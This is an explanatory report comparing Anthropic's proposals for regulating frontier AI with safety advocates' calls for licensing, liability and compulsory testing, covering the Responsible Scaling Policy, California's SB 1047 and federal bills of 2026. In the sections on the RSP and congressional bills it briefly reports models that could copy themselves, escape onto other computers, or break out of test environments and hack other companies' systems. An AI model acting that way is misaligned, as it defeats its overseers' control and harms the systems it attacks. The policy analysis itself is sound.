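# Transparency, licensing or liability: Anthropic's proposals for regulating frontier AI compared with those of AI safety advocates

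## The choices an AI safety law has to make, and who is arguing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Since 2023 these companies, legislators and campaigners have argued over what the law should require of developers. The main worry is catastrophic risk, such as that somebody could use a model to make a biological weapon or attack vital computer systems, or that a model could act on its own in ways nobody can stop. In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic asked for narrow rules, mostly duties to publish safety practices, and in June 2026 it went on to ask for outside testing. Many safety advocates (people and groups outside the companies who campaign for binding rules against severe AI risks) wanted stronger measures from the start, such as licences, strict liability or legal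 limits on computing power.

### What a law has to settle

An AI safety law can restrict developers before any harm occurs, through licensing or pre-deployment approval, or make them pay for harm afterwards, through liability. Under licensing, nobody may train or release a model without a government permit. Pre-deployment approval is narrower and forbids only releasing a model before a public body has cleared it. If liability is based on negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents in American law, the injured party must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. This rule generally applies to firms that blast rock with dynamite.

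Liability also has some effect before harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, argued in 2025 for combining licensing with liability. He reasoned that a government will never know everything a company knows about its own model, so even a developer with a permit should have money at stake. Because compensation can't undo deaths, some proposals add pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or orders against unsafe practices before they cause damage.

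A safety law must also set out what developers have to do. A transparency rule requires a developer to disclose its safety practices, test results or incidents, but not to reach any particular level of safety. A company could therefore comply in full by publishing a weak safety framework (the document in which a developer explains how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them). Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, from October 2024, acknowledges that companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". Anthropic also wanted regulators to push companies towards better frameworks, but said it was unsure how. It argued against fixed standards because the science of testing models for dangerous abilities is young, and a rule that hard-codes today's tests may impose costs without improving safety much.

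Legislators also have to decide who judges whether a model is dangerous. The developer knows the model best but has the most to gain from finding it safe. An independent evaluator, an outside body that tests models or checks risk assessments, depends on the developer for access. Green-Lowe complained that companies often show evaluators only a preview version and rush them, which they can do because no law requires them to hire evaluators at all. A government agency could compel access, provided it can recruit people with the expertise to assess the models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that lawmakers in California and New York included mandatory outside evaluation in their drafts but removed it before the bills became law, while Illinois kept it.

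When a model's safety tests are inconclusive, whether it is released depends on who has the burden of proof. If the law requires approval before release, the developer has that burden, and the model stays in the laboratory. If developers may release freely and the government has only blocking power, the authority to stop or reverse a release, the model goes out unless officials make the case against it. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its safety policy, wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". If so, a law that made developers prove safety would in 2023 have effectively banned any model dangerous enough to need the proof, a result some advocates would say the law was meant to produce.

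Nearly every proposal exempts small developers, and most set the threshold by computing power. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the thresholds count the total operations used in training, not the speed of the machine. A common American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden that his successor cancelled. Twenty thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in about 58 days. Anthropic's practical argument for regulating the underlying model rather than each use of it was that training one takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, which makes it the easiest thing to track.

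But computing power is only a proxy for danger, because a developer with a better training method could build an equally dangerous model and stay under the threshold. The European Union sets a lower threshold and, as CSIS points out, lets officials designate smaller models. It also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The American state bills cover only catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage.

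The United States must also decide whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. In October 2024 Anthropic said the ideal would be a federal law that could preempt, or override, state laws, with state laws as a backstop if Congress was too slow. The Trump administration has pushed harder for preemption. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt those it considers cumbersome. Whether preemption helps or hurts safety depends on what replaces the state laws. A strong national rule would spare companies a patchwork of state laws, but the public could end up with less protection than some states already give if the national rule is weak.

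### The Responsible Scaling Policy as a prototype

CSIS noticed that the most demanding state bills failed, while the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Much of that practice goes back to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic issued on September 19, 2023. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team advised on the text.

The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, clearly cannot cause a catastrophe. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought the other frontier models of the time probably belonged there too. These models might give some information about weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, which Anthropic's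 chief executive delivered in November 2023, describe each level as having an "if-then" structure. If a model shows certain dangerous abilities, the company will not release it or train a stronger one until certain safeguards are in place.

Anthropic's ASL-3 rules applied to a model that met either of two conditions. The first was that it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. The second was that it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a set of test tasks. The rules also applied if a model could meet either condition after further tuning that cost less than 1% as much as its training. Anthropic had to guard the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of any such model it possessed well enough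 that criminals were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. It also could not deploy the model if expert testers, trying to make it misbehave, found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse.

When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) contrasted this with merely promising to run the tests. The RSP therefore set a level of safety for the company to meet, which a transparency rule does not. It also implied that Anthropic would pause training whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet secure them. However, it defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the figures in the state bills.

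Amodei told the summit that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He called Anthropic's text a first attempt that was almost certainly imperfect, and did not want governments to copy it into law. Because nobody could predict when a model would acquire a particular dangerous skill, he argued, a rule had to combine frequent testing with safeguards that took effect only when test results showed they were needed. Companies would learn by trial which commitments were workable, and governments could then turn the best of them into testing and auditing regimes with real oversight. By October 2024 Anthropic was also arguing for legislation on the grounds that the public could not verify whether any company was following its own policy.

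As a prototype, the RSP had gaps. *Responsible Scaling*, an early critique from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objected that "substantially increase" describes a change in risk without specifying how large the risk is. It found that other industries set the maximum tolerable chance of an accident killing at least 1,000 people between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion a year, and said Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than that. It also called for outside scrutiny of the tests and a duty to warn governments, which the RSP mentioned only in one narrow case.

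Another weakness was that Anthropic's board could rewrite the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has since loosened the policy. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Loosens Safety Pledge to Compete With Its AI Peers*, Sarah Myers West described the original pledge as a promise to stop building systems the company could not control.

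### The advocates and their money

Many of the people who want stricter laws have some connection with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. This connection has hurt them politically. Green-Lowe recalled press coverage that treated AI safety advocacy as a "naive or corrupt pet project sponsored by billionaires with vested interests". But "EA-funded" is a loose label that groups together donors who make their decisions separately.

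The biggest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion and began working on AI safety in 2015. It chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, the usual criteria in effective altruism.

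Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where panels of evaluators recommend grants and Tallinn decides the final amounts. His giving overlaps with EA (the 2025 round included $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism), but Coefficient does not control it. The sums below are the grants recommended in the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

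| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | not listed |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress from 2023 until its money ran out in 2025. Its model bill called for compulsory private audits and a small federal office that could block a release if it found an audit unsatisfactory. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* attributes the group's first funding to a programme called Lightspeed Grants and to private donors. Green-Lowe, who ran the Center in its last year, has described himself as an effective altruist of fifteen years, but the EA funders Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund gave the Center nothing in 2025.

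The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. Encode began as a youth organisation and now works on state and federal bills. For both, the label is fair if Tallinn counts as an EA donor, which is a matter of judgement. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, is a similar case, though $1,392,000 of its 2025 figure was a pledge to match other people's gifts. Two of the evaluators in that round, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, but nearly all of MIRI's money came from a panel that included neither of them.

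In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding safety standards, denies any affiliation with effective altruism or with longtermism, the view that the welfare of far-future people should weigh heavily in what we do now. Its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift created its endowment. The institute's *Finances* puts its 2025 spending at $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants, and rules out donations from AI companies, naming Anthropic. The institute does have a past link to effective altruism through Open Philanthropy, which made it four grants for general support, totaling $626,000, between 2017 and 2020. That total is less than 2% of what the institute spent in 2025 alone, so the denial is reasonable as a description of its present budget.

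PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbying for a treaty against building superhuman AI, started on small donations. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, its founder recalls living on a Lightspeed grant and on donations of about $400 to $10,000 from members of Giving What We Can, an EA group whose members pledge part of their income to charity. This was EA money, but it came from individuals rather than the movement's big foundation. ControlAI, a London campaign group, appears in neither of Tallinn's lists, so they are not evidence that it is EA-funded.

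### Ties between effective altruists and Anthropic

The same circle of people helped build Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was then the movement's most famous donor, invested about $500 million; FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold the stake. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Tallinn also sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute, which will not take Anthropic's money, and he funds several groups that want far stricter laws than Anthropic has requested. Some effective altruists suspect that such ties have made the movement's big funders reluctant to back groups that confront AI companies. Green-Lowe's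 account of his failed fundraising does not support this suspicion. The funders who gave reasons cited better opportunities, doubts about politics as a route to safety, or poor reports of the Center from third parties. MIRI, which wants Anthropic's main line of work halted, was among those that gave no money.

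## Licensing and approval before release

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was one of the first people to ask Congress for a licensing system, and his own company would need a licence under it. On May 16, 2023, he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI over rules for the technology itself.

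Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified before the same subcommittee in July 2023. He said new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests before public release, with outside experts and government national security staff running some of them. He did not ask for a licensing agency, but his proposal was in substance pre-deployment approval. It went further than Anthropic's position in 2024 and 2025, when the company asked mainly for disclosure.

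### The proposals of 2023

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) worked out the reasoning in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper whose two dozen authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They described three features of frontier models that make ordinary product regulation poorly suited to them. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release, when users find new ways to prompt or extend a model. Developers can't reliably stop a released model from being misused. Models also spread, because anyone who obtains the weights can run them, and nobody can recall copies already on other people's computers.

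The paper proposed that experts set safety standards, that developers register with a regulator and report on what they were building, and that some mechanism make them comply. It treated licensing as the strongest such mechanism but did not commit to it. A government could begin with voluntary certification, or give a regulator power to fine developers who broke the standards. If it chose licensing, it could require a licence to deploy a model or to train one. A training licence applies earlier, before there are any weights to steal, but the regulator has to decide before anybody can test the model. The paper also warned that licensing could slow innovation and that the regulated companies might come to control the regulator.

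In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework for legislation. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, controlling its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and conflict-of-interest rules would limit its staff's ties to the industry. Including facial recognition made the framework much wider than the later frontier bills. The framework also did not make clear whether a company that had a testing programme but failed the tests could still get a licence.

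OpenAI's enthusiasm for licensing did not last. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. CSIS recalls OpenAI's early advocacy of licences and describes a dramatic political shift since then, with Washington more worried about overregulation.

### The Center for AI Policy's model law

The Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe's lobbying group, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024 as a model bill. No member of Congress introduced it, but it remains one of the few attempts to draft a whole licensing system as legislation. It would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with power to issue permits, track advanced AI chips and act in emergencies.

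A company that wants to train a new model must first establish which of four tiers the model belongs to: low, medium, high or extremely high concern. The tiers reflect how likely the model is to have abilities that pose a major security risk, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon or operating beyond human control. A company making a narrow tool, such as a fraud detector or software for a self-driving car, can fill in a short form for a fast-track exemption. Without that exemption, an agency concerned with major security risks would spend much of its time on products such as shopping recommenders.

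A company may go ahead with a general-purpose model of medium concern, but it must test the model during training and report the results. If the model performs much better than expected, the company must stop and apply for a permit as if it had been building a high-concern system from the start. The Center proposed this rule to deal with unexpected abilities. The rule resembles the if-then structure of Anthropic's RSP, but a large difference is that under the RSP the company itself decides whether its safeguards are good enough to continue.

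A company that expects from the start to build a high-concern model must persuade the agency that its precautions match the danger and get the permit before the project can proceed. Outside the permit process, the agency can also order a developer to stop when a system poses an imminent threat. The act also includes civil and criminal liability and protection for whistleblowers.

Neil Chilson, a technology policy specialist then at the Abundance Institute, called the Center's licensing proposal the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation he had read in his career. His complaint covered both the permits and the concentration of power in one agency, which would have written the standards, judged the applications, monitored the chips and held the emergency powers. By 2025 the Center was promoting its lighter bill, based on private audits.

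### From compulsory testing to the bills of December 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that did not comply would be barred from deploying its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did so anyway.

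Unlike a licensing scheme, the bill does not require a model to pass the tests. A developer that cooperates fully may release its model even if the results are alarming. The tests are meant to inform Congress. Within a year the department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight, and the options it must consider include nationalisation if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seems likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Even so, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the magazine Reason, argued that two bills Hawley had recently introduced would set back American AI and the economy.

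Congress did little with such ideas until the late summer of 2026, when a series of incidents involving AI agents increased the pressure to act. In mid-September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and John Kennedy was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill, but senators told Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of these proposals was advancing. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

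Advocacy groups set out their minimum demands in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed it, as did consumer groups with no particular interest in catastrophic risk. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further. They did not ask for licences. Binding standards can be enforced through licensing, or by letting companies release models without prior approval and holding them accountable if they break the rules, so groups that disagree about approval could all sign the letter.

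Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wants to require approval before release. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of his MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would create a full licensing regime run by a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and no advanced model could be released without approval. Independent verification organisations would examine the models, so the government would rely on outside testers for much of its evidence. Hashim and colleagues add that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, companies already face something close to a requirement for approval before release.

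Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). They published an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. A discussion draft is released for comment before a bill is formally introduced. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice from experts and the relevant committees.

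The draft's central idea is to put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test a model both before its release and before the company used it internally, for instance to write code or do research. The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would let the government set bounds on how fast capabilities grow. In the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states and promises civil penalties for violations. Maloy makes the more modest case that companies should be able to show they have done the necessary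 work before a powerful system goes into wide use.

Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE as the strongest of the bills before Congress, although MONITOR is the one that requires a licence. That ranking is reasonable, because a licence is only as demanding as the test behind it, and a regulator that sees a model shortly before release knows less than one whose staff have watched the company build it. SAFE also covers models that are never released. This matters because several of the incidents that alarmed Congress happened before any release, too early for a rule that applies only at release. Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and the signatories of the September letter complained that companies had not been open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

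MONITOR is stricter about the burden of proof, however, because it requires approval. Under SAFE, a model must meet the standards, but one that does can be released unless the Secretary acts to stop it, even if officials are still uneasy. How much this difference matters depends on how well the standards cover the real dangers, which nobody will know until officials have written them.

SAFE's weakest point is its timetable. The Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI. Until then, the government could stop a model but would have few of the inspectors or standards it needs to decide when to do so.

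Neither bill had come to a vote by early December 2026. By then, Anthropic had drafted its own bill. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* that, under this draft, the federal government would intervene only if the danger reached 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

### Irreversible harm and the burden of proof

The basic argument for licensing is that regulators have to act before release because some mistakes can't be corrected afterwards. A carmaker can recall cars with bad brakes, but a developer can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. If the model turns out to be useful for making a pathogen, a later order to withdraw it will stop only the people who obey.

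That argument is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, as most leading American models do. If users find a dangerous ability, the developer can switch the model off or add a filter within hours, so blocking power could be enough unless the damage came faster than the response or somebody had already stolen the weights. The case for approval before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A law could distinguish between them, although this would put the heaviest burden on the developers who share their work most freely.

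Advocates also point to industries where approval is already accepted. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal agencies would define the levels and the safeguards required at each, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies. The paper also draws on the example of the Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency, whose staff work in weapons factories and monitor production to catch problems before a weapon misfires.

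The comparison fits the examiners better than the hazard scale. An inspector at a nuclear plant can measure radiation and compare it with a known limit. The physics is settled, and plants of the same type fail in similar ways. An AI examiner has no agreed unit for measuring a model's tendency to deceive its users. Companies sorted their models into levels under policies such as the RSP largely on their own judgement, and government officials copying the method would have to make the same judgements with less experience of the models.

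### Whether the tests are good enough

Anthropic raised this objection in 2024, when it argued against fixing today's tests in law. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) about a federal framework that OpenAI proposed that year. The framework's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that "do not yet exist". The institute was not writing about licensing, but the problem is worse there. Readers can discount a weak test in a published report, but if the same test decides whether a company may sell its product, an error means either a dangerous release or a ban on something harmless.

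Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and 99 safe ones. A regulator that blocked every flagged model would stop 11 safe models for each dangerous one, and would still let one dangerous model through.

Supporters of licensing can accept those figures and still argue that its benefits exceed its costs. If each blocked model costs its developer and customers $100 million, the 99 false alarms cost about $10 billion. If each dangerous model would have done $100 billion of damage, stopping nine saves $900 billion. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumed share of models that are dangerous. If only one model in 100,000 is dangerous, a flagged model has roughly a 9 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. The expected damage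 from releasing it is then about $9 million, far less than the $100 million cost of blocking it. Nobody can measure the true share, because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale. Much of the disagreement over licensing is about this number, and better tests would only partly narrow it.

The advocates also reply that ignorance is a reason to wait. If a company can't tell whether its model would help a terrorist, they see no reason why the public should bear the risk while it finds out. They expect licensing to improve the tests too, since a company that can't sell without good evidence has a strong motive to pay for the research. Drug regulation gives this argument some support, because drug companies run large clinical trials chiefly to satisfy regulators. But clinical trials were an established method before American law made them a condition of approval in 1962, whereas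 researchers are still learning to produce the evidence that AI regulators would demand. An agency might therefore accept whatever the companies can supply, and the permit would then give the public false assurance.

### Delay, capture and political abuse

The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review. Ten months could be the entire useful life of an AI model. Altman's 2025 objection was also about competition, because an American permit requirement delays American companies but does nothing to stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing its model weights. Delay can also harm safety if it holds back a model that would have helped people find and fix vulnerabilities in their software.

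A legal deadline is the obvious remedy, but the law must then say what happens if the agency misses it. If the model is automatically refused, an understaffed agency can block it by doing nothing. Automatic approval would move the burden of proof back to the government, and a company with a complicated model could simply wait for the deadline to pass. Putting evaluators inside companies eases this dilemma, since they can start work during training and have most of their findings ready when the company wants to release the model. But the government must find people able to do the work and pay them salaries that compete with those of the laboratories they would be inspecting.

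Critics also suspect that licensing serves incumbents. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and test reports over billions in revenue, and it has staff who can help officials write the standards. When OpenAI asked for licences in 2023, many people in the open-source community assumed that it wanted to keep smaller rivals out. Supporters of licensing usually reply that the rules would apply only to developers already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model, for whom a permit application is a minor cost. That would be true when the law passed, but as chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold would catch smaller companies every year unless somebody raised it. OpenAI's chief executive later argued against licensing, which weakens the suspicion about the company's motives.

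Regulators can also be captured through familiarity. An examiner who spends years in the same office as a company's engineers may begin to see problems as they do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, limits how long each can stay at one site. An AI law could borrow this rule, though it would need more experts to rotate. Senator Schiff, who favours independent monitors, instead argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation is needed to make every company accept them, rather than letting each company choose.

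A hostile government can also use its power to withhold permits to apply political pressure. In September 2025, for example, Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and spoke of consequences for the federally licensed stations that carried his programme. ABC suspended the show within hours, before the commission had taken any formal action. An AI developer whose product answers political questions for millions of people would be open to the same pressure, and officials could apply it without mentioning politics, by asking for another round of tests.

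Advocates answer that a law can limit this by stating the grounds for refusal, requiring written reasons and giving companies a quick appeal to a court. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process in their outline. Such protections work better against an order than against a delay, because a judge can review a decision more easily than the absence of one. Blocking power is therefore somewhat safer than licensing under a government one does not trust, since officials who want to stop a model must do so openly and defend the decision. Having to defend it also makes blocking power slower and weaker when the danger is real but the proof is incomplete, which is the situation the advocates have in mind.

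## California's SB 1047 and Anthropic's amendments

Congress never came close to passing a licensing law, but in 2024 California's legislature passed a milder bill with some of the same aims. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those that did not. Anthropic asked for extensive changes in July, the legislature made roughly half of them in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill in September.

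### The bill before Anthropic's letter

Three advocacy groups co-sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited researchers in the field, as supporters. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI eventually opposed it too, while Elon Musk supported it.

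The bill changed a good deal before Anthropic commented on it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the version of March 20, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or likely to perform as well as such a model. Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a "hazardous capability". If so, it certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the bill's requirements. Otherwise, it had to adopt a list of safeguards and could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained.

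The Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. An Assembly committee agreed in June and removed the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model had the same duties. By then the bill also had a cost test, so it covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the FLOP threshold, so the bill would at first have covered no model on the market.

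The cost test addresses the concern that a fixed FLOP threshold would cover smaller companies as chips get cheaper. But it also lets models escape regulation as prices fall. If the price of computing halves, a training run that cost $120 million costs $60 million and is no longer covered, though the model is just as dangerous. The committee recognized this problem and noted that only the legislature could lower the dollar figure.

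Before training a model, a covered developer had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run and the conditions for shutting the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on vital infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

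Open-source developers feared that the shutdown duty would require them to build a kill switch into models that other people would download. The June amendments limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Developers were still responsible for versions that others had modified using up to nearly a third of the original training computation, which was a harder problem for open-source developers. The committee doubted that anyone could guarantee safety across that range, citing OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples.

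A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued safety guidance, accredited auditors and advised the attorney general on violations. No official would have had to approve a model, so the committee was right in the narrow sense when it insisted that this was not a licensing regime. But from 2028, the June text would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model, which is pre-deployment approval by a private firm. The final bill dropped the certificate but kept annual audits.

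The bill also regulated companies that rent out computing power. Its rules covered operators of clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second, enough at full speed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under twelve days. When a customer bought enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was and how it paid, ask whether it intended to train such a model, and be able to cut off its access. Operators and developers also had to publish uniform prices, although this requirement had no obvious connection to preventing catastrophes.

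The bill gave enforcement to the attorney general. In the spring version, a court could order a shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent. Fines required neither, and could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, or 30% for a repeat violation.

### What Anthropic asked for in July

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23 that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if the legislature made every change listed in the letter, and said it might or might not do so if the legislature made only some.

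Anthropic approved of what it called the bill's "safety core": large developers should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, the state could sue a developer whose plan fell short of the legal standard, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry, but that nobody yet knew which precautions worked in AI. It said its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, yet found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. The company argued that a state office with no experience of building frontier models would probably do worse, and might force everyone to adopt its mistakes.

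Anthropic wanted to replace this with deterrence. A developer would have to publish a plan, but the state would not prescribe its contents. Before any harm, the state could act only if the developer failed to publish or carry out its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent danger of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

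Suppose somebody uses a model to make a pathogen that kills people. If most developers screen for such requests and this one did not, its safety plan was worse than the industry's and that gap contributed to the deaths, so the developer shares the liability even though somebody else committed the crime. If its plan was as good as any other developer's, it may not be liable. This is negligence rather than strict liability, but it goes further than the law does for most products. Anthropic pointed out that nobody would blame a laptop maker for an attack planned on a laptop, but said an AI model is different because its developer can train it to refuse.

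This approach has considerable merit because the developer knows more about its model than any official and can change its safeguards in a week, whereas changing a regulation takes months or years. Anthropic also hoped to win over people who doubted that catastrophes were likely, since they could "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril.

That last argument also shows the scheme's weakness, because a company that misjudges the risk endangers other people too. If a company puts the chance of a $10 billion disaster at one in 100,000, it expects to lose $100,000 and won't spend $5 million on a safeguard. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the expected damage is $10 million and the safeguard was worth buying. Deterrence works best on companies that already take the danger seriously, but a safety law is needed mostly for the others. A rule enforced in advance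 would reach them if the state knew which safeguard to require. Much of the argument over pre-harm enforcement therefore depends on whether one expects worse errors from the least careful company or from the regulator.

Judging a plan by comparison with other plans also has the drawback that, if the whole industry is careless, the best plan may still be poor. American courts can find an entire trade negligent, as one did in 1932 in a case about tugboats without radios, but a developer sued under a rule that compares plans would point to its competitors in its defense.

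### What the August text adopted

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on August 15. News reports said that under the amended bill, the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* credited this change to Anthropic and said the state could still ask a company to stop a dangerous operation.

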